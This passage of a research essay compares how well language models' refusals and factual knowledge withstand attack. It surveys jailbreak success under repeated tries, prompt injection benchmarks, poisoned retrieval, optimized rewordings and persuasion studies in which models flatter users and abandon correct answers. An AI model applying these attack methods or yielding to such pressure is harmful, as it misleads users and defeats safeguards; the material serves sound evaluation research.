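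Both conventions are reasonable. A programmer with an automatic checker can discard 99 bad answers and keep the good one, and an attacker can do much the same. But someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine usually reads only one answer, so neither figure for 100 tries is much use to them.

Repeating a request can get a harmful answer even without a clever attack. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, an old, small model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. The model refused every request when asked once. When the researchers repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that an automated judge rated as harmful. In an informal check by hand, the share was about 42%.

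Companies differ in how many tries they report. VentureBeat compared their 2026 safety documents and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 tries on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real results can be very different from what it predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark got past the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Under the formula's assumptions, the rate would have been about 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100.

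The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of failing on each try, in which case about 63% of requests fail at least once in 100 tries. It could also mean that one request in 100 always fails and the rest never do, in which case that share stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries.

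Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of variety in both mathematics problems and jailbreaks. For any one item, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. But a few items have such a tiny chance of success that they hold out for thousands of tries, and they slow the average down. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a flexible family of probability curves. For a large number of tries $N$, the attack success rate is then approximately

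$$\text{ASR}(N)\approx 1-cN^{-a}$$

The constants $c$ and $a$ depend on how the chances vary between requests, and $a$ is smaller when more requests are nearly unbreakable. Using 100 tries per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a simple attack that randomly alters the text of a request did worse than a rival on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

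Dependence between tries may matter even more for facts. A model with 95% accuracy might be right every time on 95 questions out of 100 and wrong every time on the other five. Asking again would then reveal no new errors, and the 99.4% in the example would be badly wrong. If factual errors are stable like this while failures to refuse are scattered across requests, repeated tries would lower scores for values more than scores for knowledge. Pooling the tries would then reveal a real difference between the two. A benchmark that asks each question once can't show whether failures follow this pattern.

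Dependence between attempts can also make attacks more effective than the formula predicts. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

### Deciding what counts as success

Responses to harmful requests are harder to score than answers to factual questions, and the scoring method can change the result dramatically. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models and scored the responses in several ways. One method counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, translating requests into less common languages was the most successful attack, at 96.0%. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attack came last, at 2.7%. In a sample of 50 responses from one of the models, 31 just translated the request back into English.

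A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. Over 100 harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of marking at least one as harmful. A model that never broke its rule would then have the same measured failure rate as the model in the earlier example, which broke its rule once in 100 tries.

In some tests, it is unclear whether the model ever had the value being tested. Schwinn and colleagues note that some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models reproduce the text even without an attack, so their scores reflect a design choice rather than a lack of robustness.

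Unclear scoring explains less of the gap than the other two mismatches. It can lead to undercounting successful attacks as well as overcounting them. One of Nguyen and colleagues' judges gave an attack based on science fiction a success rate of zero, while another gave it 37.3%. Unclear scoring also can't explain failures on flagrant requests, such as those that FAR.AI's outside experts screened for having little or no legitimate use.

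### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Testers have to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals they care about, what resources and information the attacker has, and how they combine repeated attempts. The second is measurement validity: the test must measure those quantities accurately.

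One published comparison that fails the first condition reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. But the new attack got 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the established attack got only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

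They then tested repetition alone by giving Llama 2-7B each of a set of supposedly harmful requests 50 times, with no jailbreak, on a setting that makes its answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although it used a different judge.

That set of requests also had trouble with the second condition. Of the ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's ban on political activities, the researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Judges can cause further trouble even when their overall accuracy is the same for every model. If $q$ is the true rate of harmful answers, the expected measured rate is

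$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot q+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-q)$$

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly marks as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly marks as harmful. In one of the researchers' examples, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model.

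Chouldechova and colleagues discuss comparisons between attacks or between models. The usual comparison between knowledge and values does worse by their standard, because it fails the first condition however accurate the judges are. Benchmark accuracy estimates how often a model is right on a population of questions when nobody is interfering, while an attack success rate estimates how often an attacker with a certain budget succeeds. Even perfect measurements of both would not show whether the model's knowledge or its values are more robust.

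### What Wolf's theorem proves

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that depends on strong assumptions and isn't specifically about harm. Some people cite the proof, which came up in the LessWrong discussion, because they think it shows that mathematics guarantees jailbreaks.

The theorem uses a score from −1 to +1 for how well a sentence does on some behavior, such as politeness. It treats the unprompted model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

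$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the bad component's share, which may be tiny. One way to picture the components is as different sources of training text, some rude and some polite. The theorem needs the bad component to meet two conditions:

- Its average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt.
- It must remain distinguishable from the good component. However much text it has already written, its next sentence must on average be more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale.

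Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any small $\epsilon>0$, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The number of sentences this prompt needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

In the proof, each sentence of a prompt written in the style of the bad component multiplies the odds that the text comes from that component by roughly $e^{\beta}$. Making $\alpha$ smaller lengthens the required prompt only a little, because the length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is two in a billion, $\beta$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, three sentences are enough. Those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie within the ranges that the researchers estimated for Llama models, using specially trained models as stand-ins for the components.

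The proof does not require the score to measure harm. Wolf and colleagues list honesty among the behaviors it could cover, and it could also measure whether statements about geography are true. If a model has learned, perhaps from flat-earth websites, a component that keeps producing falsehoods, and that component meets the same conditions, then some prompt will get the model to write falsehoods. This application to facts is an inference, but it uses the same proof. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that prompts can break a model's values but not its knowledge.

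The theorem applies only if the model has a component that misbehaves persistently. A model that makes a random slip in one sentence out of a thousand may have no such component. If the bad component is only mildly bad, the theorem guarantees only mildly bad behavior. It also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a complete set of instructions for a weapon. People often overstate the theorem by saying that a prompt can bring out any behavior with a nonzero probability. The paper's abstract comes close to this wording, though it adds that the result holds within the paper's framework.

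Proving that a prompt exists also doesn't show that an attacker can find it. The proof takes its sentences from the bad component, which a real attacker can't access, although a specially trained substitute worked on a Llama 2 model. The researchers accept that limiting prompt length might protect a model in theory. The theorem also doesn't cover filters on incoming prompts.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (the wording around it), and allow the attacker to change only the query. They conclude that jailbreaks cannot be prevented, but they assume that after safety training the model can still produce the harmful explanations it learned in pretraining. Their result would not apply to training that really removed those explanations.

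### The cost of breaking each

Even if both kinds of answer can break, values could be far easier to break than knowledge. Wolf and colleagues' formula allows for this, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ between harmful and false statements. Their experiments suggest how a gap might arise, since their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as high for a model with post-training as for one without it. Post-training may therefore make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with a short prompt. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, and it is unclear whether anything similar happens with false statements.

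Tseng and colleagues partly define robustness as the amount of computing power it takes to train an adversary that wins. The same idea gives a clear meaning to the claim that language models' values are less robust than their knowledge. Let $B_v$ be the smallest budget with which an attacker can break half of a model's proper refusals, and $B_k$ the smallest budget with which the same attacker can turn half of its correct answers into wrong ones. The claim is then that $B_v<B_k$.

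Jailbreak studies provide some evidence about $B_v$. FAR.AI's estimate of \$58 for finding a universal attack on Grok 4.5 suggests that it can be very low. An ordinary benchmark provides almost no evidence about $B_k$, because it doesn't include attacks. A model that scores 90% could have a $B_k$ of ten dollars or ten million dollars.

Breaking a skill can take a lot of computation, as it did with KataGo. The developer's training run took more than 15,000 days of work for a single graphics processor, and discovering the weakness took 14% of that, or about 2,100 days. People who learned the trick could then reuse it with almost no effort. But Go is too different from chemistry or geography for the KataGo figure to serve as an estimate of $B_k$ for a language model.

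There is also some evidence that the gap is real. Recent Claude models kept most of their accuracy when jailbroken, although those attackers weren't trying to make the answers wrong. The three mismatches show that the usual tests don't measure the gap, but they don't show that it is absent. Estimating $B_k$ requires attacks that try to make the model answer factual questions wrongly.

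## How factual answers hold up under attack

Attackers can make chatbots wrong about facts, sometimes with little effort. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (May 2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave chatbots with web search multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. Four leading models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. The researchers then tested the same models on altered questions, each with one false detail, such as the wrong person or date. Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%, close to the 17% or so expected from picking at random among the six options.

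| Model | Chose the right option | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Each model answered 100 altered questions, so the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points, which is far too small to explain the drop.

The scoring was strict, though. The altered questions had a sixth option such as "none of the above", and in the researchers' worked example that was the only right answer, even though a model could in principle succeed either by rejecting the false detail or by recovering the true facts despite it. The real story was that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had died at 84. In the altered question, the person who had died was his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., and the model had to give the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's name, which is roughly accurate, but it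 accepted the false report that he had died. The father's real birth name was also an option, so a model that noticed the mix-up and answered about the father would have been marked wrong too.

The table's last column therefore better shows how often the false details fooled the models. GPT-5 let them pass 64% of the time and Gemini 20%. Claude noticed 78% of them but chose the right option on only 46% of the questions, so many of its errors came after it had noticed the false detail.

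Questions about recent news also test how well a model searches the web, because all the events happened after the models' training data ended. Without search, models got 51–61% of the ordinary North American questions right, partly by informed guessing, compared with 89–97% with search. Most errors on ordinary questions came from finding the wrong article or none at all. Some of the drop on altered questions may also come from searching for an event that never happened. Suzgun and colleagues call the altered questions suggestive probes and don't treat the scores as estimates of everyday performance.

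### False claims about facts learned in training

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 prompts about health, finance and law to test what models learned in training. Each prompt presents a falsehood as common knowledge and then asks a question. Another language model judged whether someone reading the answer would realize that the claim was false. GPT-5 corrected the claim 90.2% of the time on average, and five models with downloadable weights did so 69.3–78.2% of the time.

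Many of the failures were blank or garbled responses. When the researchers removed every question on which a model had failed this way, Qwen3-Next-80B scored highest at 94.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 91.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B scored lowest at 74.9%. Confident falsehoods of this kind therefore fool the better models fairly rarely.

Even those failures need not involve a wrong answer. One prompt made a false claim about a financial ratio and then asked about a different ratio. All six models failed to correct the claim, but a model could ignore it and still answer the question perfectly. An automated checker also looked up each fact in Qwen3-30B's longer answers, and found an average of 7.70 correct facts when the prompt contained a false claim and 7.65 when it didn't. Overall, the false claims had no significant effect on accuracy, although this test covered only one mid-sized model. Leaving a false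 claim uncorrected can still mislead the user, but it is a milder failure than adding new ones.

A model might also accept a falsehood simply because it doesn't know the truth. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tried to rule this out by using falsehoods that the models had produced themselves. Their method, HAUNT, has three steps:

- The model writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films.
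- The model sees the statements again without their labels and judges which are true.
- In a friendly conversation, a user names the two false statements as favorite scenes from the film.

In the second step, the five models were 92–99% accurate on their own statements, excluding cases where they said they didn't know. They differed much more in the conversation. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 64.6% of the false scenes and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%, often praising the user's taste. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 very few. Most of the statements that fooled a model were ones it had correctly judged false in the second step. The results for 1,000 novels were similar.

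Nobody checked most of these statements against the films, so a model that changed its answer may occasionally have been correcting an earlier mistake, but this is unlikely to explain failure rates near 60%. It is harder to say whether the models could no longer retrieve the facts or were just agreeing with the attacks, which depends on what information a model still has when it gives a wrong answer.

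GPT-5 did much worse when the user asked about a scene it had never considered. In another experiment, the user asked about a film's scene with a reference to Hitler. About 12% of the films contain such a reference, but GPT-5 confirmed it for 46.1% of all the films, and for 67.9% when the user insisted. Claude Opus 4 confirmed it for 7.8%, and for 9.2% when the user insisted. It may be easier for a model to reject a scene that contradicts the plot than to be sure that a film never mentions something.

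### Persuasion over several turns

A user who keeps arguing applies more pressure than one who makes a single false claim. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six small or older models yes-or-no questions, then argued for the wrong answer over up to four turns. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again separately, so that a model couldn't pass by politely disagreeing with the argument if its answer had changed.

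The robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model first answered correctly but abandoned that answer by the fourth turn. The published formula divides by all the questions, so the score is only roughly 100% minus the flip rate. The average score was 43.5% on general knowledge and 18.0% on medical research. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 84.0% and 42.9%. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, scored 4.3% and 1.5%, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first argument.

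Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3% across these questions and a set of judgments about hate speech, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 32.5%. Asking models to state their confidence made them less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

An instruction to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments helped much more. On a set of questions chosen because models had given in on them, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 60.1% to 95.0%, but Llama 3.3-70B's only from 13.1% to 39.2%. Much of the weakness may therefore come from how readily a model defers to the user, which developers can change without teaching it new facts. If they reduce deference too far, however, the model could reject users' arguments even when the users are right.

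None of these six was a leading model by 2026, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. Claude's results in HAUNT suggest that some newer models resist a user's false claims far better, but the two experiments used different questions and different kinds of pressure.

### Planted evidence

False passages in the documents a chatbot consults can mislead it. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) describes an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which added five false passages per targeted question to the documents a model consulted. The attack succeeded 90–99% of the time against GPT-4. The paper also cites research showing that an attacker could plant malicious content in widely used collections of text, including copies of Wikipedia, for under $60.

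Those success rates are as high as those of many jailbreaks, but they are a doubtful measure of how well a model's knowledge withstands attack. Developers often want a model to rely on the documents it is given over its memory, which may be out of date, so a model that repeats a planted falsehood is partly behaving as intended. A well-informed person given a forged encyclopedia might make the same mistake.

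Qazi and colleagues attacked an automated fact-checker by adding fluent false evidence, written by a language model, to the collection it was trained on. The false sentences made up only 3.1–7.4% of the collection. On a task with six possible verdicts, the fact-checker's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. On a task with three verdicts, it never fell by more than about 15%. However, a small classifier reached the verdicts, not a chatbot, and the evidence it saw during the final test was clean. The experiment therefore tested the effect of corrupted training, and can't show how easily false evidence would mislead a chatbot in use.

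### Questions optimized to cause errors

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) tested an early attack of this kind in *LLM Lies*, optimizing text to make a chatbot state an invented fact. They chose a false answer, such as the wrong winner of an election, and kept replacing pieces of the question to make that answer more likely. When they changed only a few pieces, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 54% on LLaMA2-7B-chat. Strings of nonsense worked 81% and 31% of the time, respectively. Both models were small, and the attack needed access to their weights.

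An attack that garbles a question may make the question unfair. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for natural rewordings with the same meaning. One language model proposed rewordings, another rejected those that changed the meaning, and the search kept the ones that made a chosen wrong answer most probable. The 347 test questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and before the attack every target model gave the right answer the highest probability. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 30 tries produced a wrong answer with a false explanation.

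| Model | Original question, 30 tries | Optimized rewording, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The middle column shows that Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer at least once on nearly two-thirds of the questions, even though they were unaltered and the model assigned the right answer the highest probability. Its factual errors therefore include questions that it sometimes answers correctly. Repeated tries can make its knowledge look much worse, as they do with refusals. The effect was much smaller for Qwen.

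Liang and colleagues also tried a well-known jailbreaking method that adds optimized nonsense to the prompt. It succeeded on 6.3% of the questions for Llama-3-3B, far below the rate with the questions unchanged, because the nonsense initially made the chosen wrong answer less likely and the search never recovered from that drop. A method that overcomes refusals well may therefore be bad at inducing factual errors, at least without some adaptation.

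Some of the measured success could come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning. Two people checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions. One disagreed with about 23% of the rewordings it had approved, and the other with about 32%.

Newer models are vulnerable to this kind of search too. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio adapted several jailbreaking methods to search for harmful rewordings of a question. They gave ten models documents to answer from and let the attacks change only the question. The attacks made the models' answers less faithful to the documents, by as much as 50% for GPT-5-mini.

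This experiment tests whether a model uses the text in front of it, so it provides little evidence about facts learned in training. Two of the methods also pushed the model toward saying that it couldn't answer, which is unhelpful but isn't a false statement about the world. Sharma and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on faithfulness, but it would be more accurate to call it an upper bound on worst-case faithfulness, because a better search might find more damaging questions.

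### Why these numbers probably understate the worst case

Most of the attacks on factual answers follow fixed scripts. The altered news questions were the same for every model. HAUNT takes its falsehoods from the model under test, but the user's side of the conversation follows a plan. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tests newer reasoning models with eight kinds of follow-up, including expressions of doubt, emotional appeals and claims of expertise. It varies their order from question to question, but the attacker doesn't learn from the replies which kind works best.

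In Franco's jailbreak tests, an adaptive search worked on Claude Opus 4.8 about 50 times as often as fixed disguises did. If attacks on facts behave similarly, Claude's good results in HAUNT are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Nobody in these studies ran both kinds of attack on the same model's factual knowledge, so the ratio for facts might be quite different.

The optimized attacks on facts also had handicaps. The rewordings had to keep the meaning of the question, whereas most jailbreakers can surround a request with anything they like. Liang and colleagues attacked small or inexpensive models, and Sharma and colleagues tested models' use of documents. A good estimate of $B_k$, the effort needed to break a model's knowledge, would require an optimized search against facts that a leading 2026 model had learned in training, and none of these experiments ran one.

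The news study and *AdversaRiskQA* both count some answers that contain no new falsehood as failures. Correcting for this would lower the measured error rates, perhaps by a lot for GPT-5 in the news study. But it wouldn't make the attacks any stronger, so a better attacker could probably still cause many more errors than most of these studies found.

### Well-known facts and arithmetic

Even a strong attacker may find it very hard to make a model get some facts wrong. The capital of France appears many times in a model's training data, and a model can recalculate a sum. But an obscure medical finding may appear only once or twice. If the facts people rely on most are also the hardest to attack, errors on obscure questions would make a model's knowledge look more fragile than it is.

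Some evidence suggests that models defend well-known facts better than obscure ones. Szelestey and colleagues found that, excluding invalid responses, models corrected an average of 98.2% of false claims about basic finance and 78.3% of those about advanced finance. In health, the figures were 90.0% and 78.5%. All six models in the persuasion study held out better on general knowledge than on medical research, though the two sets of questions also differ in ways other than how well known the facts are. Dutta and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more about Hollywood films than Bollywood films, but they measured this before the models were put under pressure.

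Law was an exception, with 77.6% on basic questions and 88.1% on advanced ones. The researchers suggest that legal myths are common in training data. A subject can appear often in training data because people are often wrong about it, so how often it appears doesn't reliably predict how well a model will resist falsehoods about it.

The evidence on arithmetic is more mixed. Zaremba and colleagues gave models a two-digit sum, a multiplication or a harder mathematics problem, and put the attacker's text beside it in a marked section that the model was told to ignore. Letting the model reason for longer often reduced the attacker's success almost to zero. This is the best evidence that a model can defend a checkable answer against an optimized attack.

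Irrelevant text can cause models to get calculations wrong. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bengali math word problems with irrelevant details added. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length did better overall but still lost 14.2–19.9 percentage points, and they used about five times as much text as standard models. Details about people or things related to the subject of the problem reduced accuracy the most.

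*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) goes further by inserting an unrelated task, such as a coding or logic problem. The five kinds of reasoning task diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers on 0.3–5.9% of general-knowledge questions but 40.5–86.9% of mathematics problems, depending on the kind. The arithmetic distractor diverted DeepSeek-R1 on nearly every question in both subjects. These failures may come from misidentifying which task to do, so they don't necessarily show that a model can't solve the original problem.

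Liang and colleagues also found that, on the stronger models, optimized rewordings did less damage in a few subjects that depend mainly on recall, including law and philosophy, than in subjects that require reasoning. A recalled answer may be safer than one worked out in steps when an attacker can interfere with those steps.

The effort an attacker needs to make a model give wrong factual answers therefore depends heavily on the questions. It could be low for a test of recent medical findings and very high for a test of world capitals.

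## Experiments that put the same pressure on facts and values

Two experiments used the same persuasion on models' factual and value-laden answers and got opposite results. A third tested attacks on tasks involving arithmetic, clear rules and harmful requests. Its results depended more on how clearly the task defined a failure than on whether the target was a fact or a value.

### Three turns of misleading argument

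Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and the safety questions came from SALAD-Bench and each had only one safe answer. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user spent three turns arguing for a wrong option. Every message asserted that this option was correct, and most added an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authorities, hope or fear. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again without adding this check to the conversation.

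| Model | Knowledge: right at first | Knowledge: flip rate | Safety: right at first | Safety: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |
| Mean of nine models | 38.9% | 79.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

All nine models lost a larger share of their right answers on knowledge than on safety. Taken at face value, this contradicts the common view that models' knowledge is more stable than their values.

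However, the knowledge questions were much harder. The flip rate counts only answers that were right at first, but a model that gets 39% of questions right is probably unsure of many of those answers, and some will be lucky guesses. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge fell to 27.32%. This is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong from the start, but the paper's text wrongly describes it as how often the model kept a correct answer. GPT-4o kept 49% of its right answers, so its low starting point contributes about as much to the 27.32% figure as the persuasion does.

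The wrong options may not have been equally tempting either. GPT-4o-mini picked the most plausible wrong answer for the user to argue for, but it refused for some of the safety questions, so the researchers used the first wrong option on the list for those.

Tan and colleagues also had the user argue for the right answer when a model had started with a wrong one. Models accepted 93% of these corrections on knowledge but only 54% on safety. GPT-4o accepted 85% on knowledge and 26% on safety. At least part of the apparent robustness on safety is therefore a general reluctance to change answers, even wrong ones.

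Further training changed these results. Llama 3.1 8B initially gave up nearly all its right answers on both kinds of question. After one copy was trained on sample conversations that rewarded resisting bad arguments, it flipped on only 6.6% of knowledge questions and 0.7% of safety questions, but it accepted only 14% of corrections on knowledge and 1% on safety. Another copy also learned to accept good corrections, and it flipped on 73.5% of knowledge questions and 14.0% of safety questions, a gap of about 60 percentage points where there had been almost none. The gap in any one model may therefore reflect its post-training more than a general difference between facts and values.

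### Endorsements without arguments

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) used a simpler kind of pressure. Before each question, they added a note that experts or a majority of respondents favored one of the two options, without giving a reason. The 1,000 factual questions came from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, which labels each answer as right or wrong. The researchers varied the source, strength and direction of the endorsement, as well as the model's instructions, and collected 972,000 responses from nine models.

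Under the strongest misleading notes, the mean flip rate was 32% for facts and 37% for morals. For GPT-4o, it was 6% and 13%. Kim and Flanigan also measured whether models tell good pressure from bad, using a ratio they call compliance asymmetry:

$$A=\frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}}$$

The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the flip rate under misleading notes. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when the note supports the right option. A ratio of BCR to HCR well above 1 means that the model follows helpful notes more readily than misleading ones. The mean ratio was 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals.

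| Model | Facts: right at first | Facts: flip rate | Morals: flip rate | Facts: ratio | Morals: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 6.4% | 13.1% | 3.26 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 2.43 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 33.4% | 68.2% | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 25.1% | 45.6% | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 26.6% | 36.0% | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
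| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 42.4% | 67.9% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 67.9% | 11.5% | 1.05 | 1.11 |

According to the paper's text, the moral flip rate was higher in all nine models, but its table shows this for only seven. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The latter, the smallest model, gave up 67.9% of its right answers on facts and only 11.5% on morals. Without it, the mean flip rates would be 27% for facts and 40% for morals.

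Models that knew more of the facts gave up fewer of them (a rank correlation of −0.78) and had higher ratios on facts (+0.82). On morals, neither the flip rate (+0.03) nor the ratio (−0.07) was clearly related to capability. These trends suggest that values are less robust, and Kim and Flanigan conclude that making models larger is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. But they measured capability by accuracy on the same factual questions, so the trend for facts may partly reflect that a model is surer of its answers on a test it finds easy.

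The moral results have a more serious problem. Models chose the answer that ETHICS labels as right only 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4o only 48.6%. With two options and balanced labels, that is what random guessing would produce. Suppose a model's answers have nothing to do with the labels, and it switches with probability $s$ whenever a note favors the other option. Among the answers that happen to match the label, a misleading note makes it switch with probability $s$. Among the rest, a helpful note also makes it switch with probability $s$. Then

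$$A=\frac{s}{s}=1$$

whatever the value of $s$. A ratio near 1 is therefore what chance answers would give, and it can't show that models ignore the direction of moral pressure.

The models don't seem to have been guessing at random, however. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same answer before any pressure. Their published counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions (67%) met this threshold, whereas models guessing independently would agree this widely on only about 18%. On these questions, the models' answers still matched the label just 51% of the time, compared with 78% on the equivalent factual questions. The models may have shared a habit, such as preferring the first option, or the conversion to a two-option format may have garbled the questions. In either case, the flip rates would be weak evidence about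 moral judgment.

The researchers best address the worry about uncertainty by comparing only answers to which a model gave a probability above 90%. Among these, the flip rate was 41.2% for morals and 19.3% for facts. However, this check covered seven models, and the difference between their moral and factual rates was not statistically significant. A model could also give an answer a high probability because it strongly prefers that option's letter.

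The ratio is quite different in Tan and colleagues' data, where most models scored well above 50% on the safety questions. Calculated in the same way from their flip rates, the ratio is 1.67 on knowledge and 2.11 on safety for GPT-4o, and 1.35 and 2.62 for GPT-4o-mini. Five of the seven open models had ratios below 1 on safety, so they followed bad arguments more readily than good ones. Models therefore vary greatly in how well they tell good arguments from bad ones on safety questions, and the ratio is not generally near 1 on questions about values.

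### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences between the models can't explain why the results conflict, because both studies tested some of the same models. GPT-4o-mini changed 71% of its knowledge answers and 24% of its safety answers in response to Tan and colleagues' arguments. With Kim and Flanigan's endorsements, it changed 33% of its factual answers and 68% of its moral ones.

Models gave way more often on knowledge than on safety in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but more often on morals than on facts in Kim and Flanigan's. One likely explanation is that the questions differed in difficulty, since in both experiments models gave way more often on the kind of question they got wrong more often. Their average starting accuracy was 39% on knowledge and 70% on safety in Tan and colleagues' experiment, and 69% on facts and 50% on morals in Kim and Flanigan's.

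A simple calculation shows why restricting the flip rate to right answers doesn't solve this. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a two-option question or tosses a coin. If its accuracy is $a$, its lucky guesses are as common as its unlucky ones, so their share of its right answers is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a model either knows the answer or guesses between two equally likely options, about 18% of its right answers are lucky guesses at 85% accuracy, 45% at 69% accuracy, and all of them at 50% accuracy. A model has little reason to stick to a guess when an expert disagrees. The assumption is crude, especially for TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract confident wrong answers.

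The experiments also tested different kinds of values. Developers work hard in post-training to make models recognize dangerous requests, so choosing the safe option on SALAD-Bench is close to what they train for. They may do much less to settle how models answer everyday questions about duty or fairness. If so, both results could be right, because models' answers could be harder to change on the rules their developers stress than on difficult facts, but easier to change on other moral judgments than on easy facts.

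The two persuasion experiments mostly tested what models say about safety and morality. Unlike jailbreaks, neither tested whether a model would act on its values. A model can pick the safe option in a quiz and still help someone build a weapon.

### Arithmetic, clear rules and harmful requests

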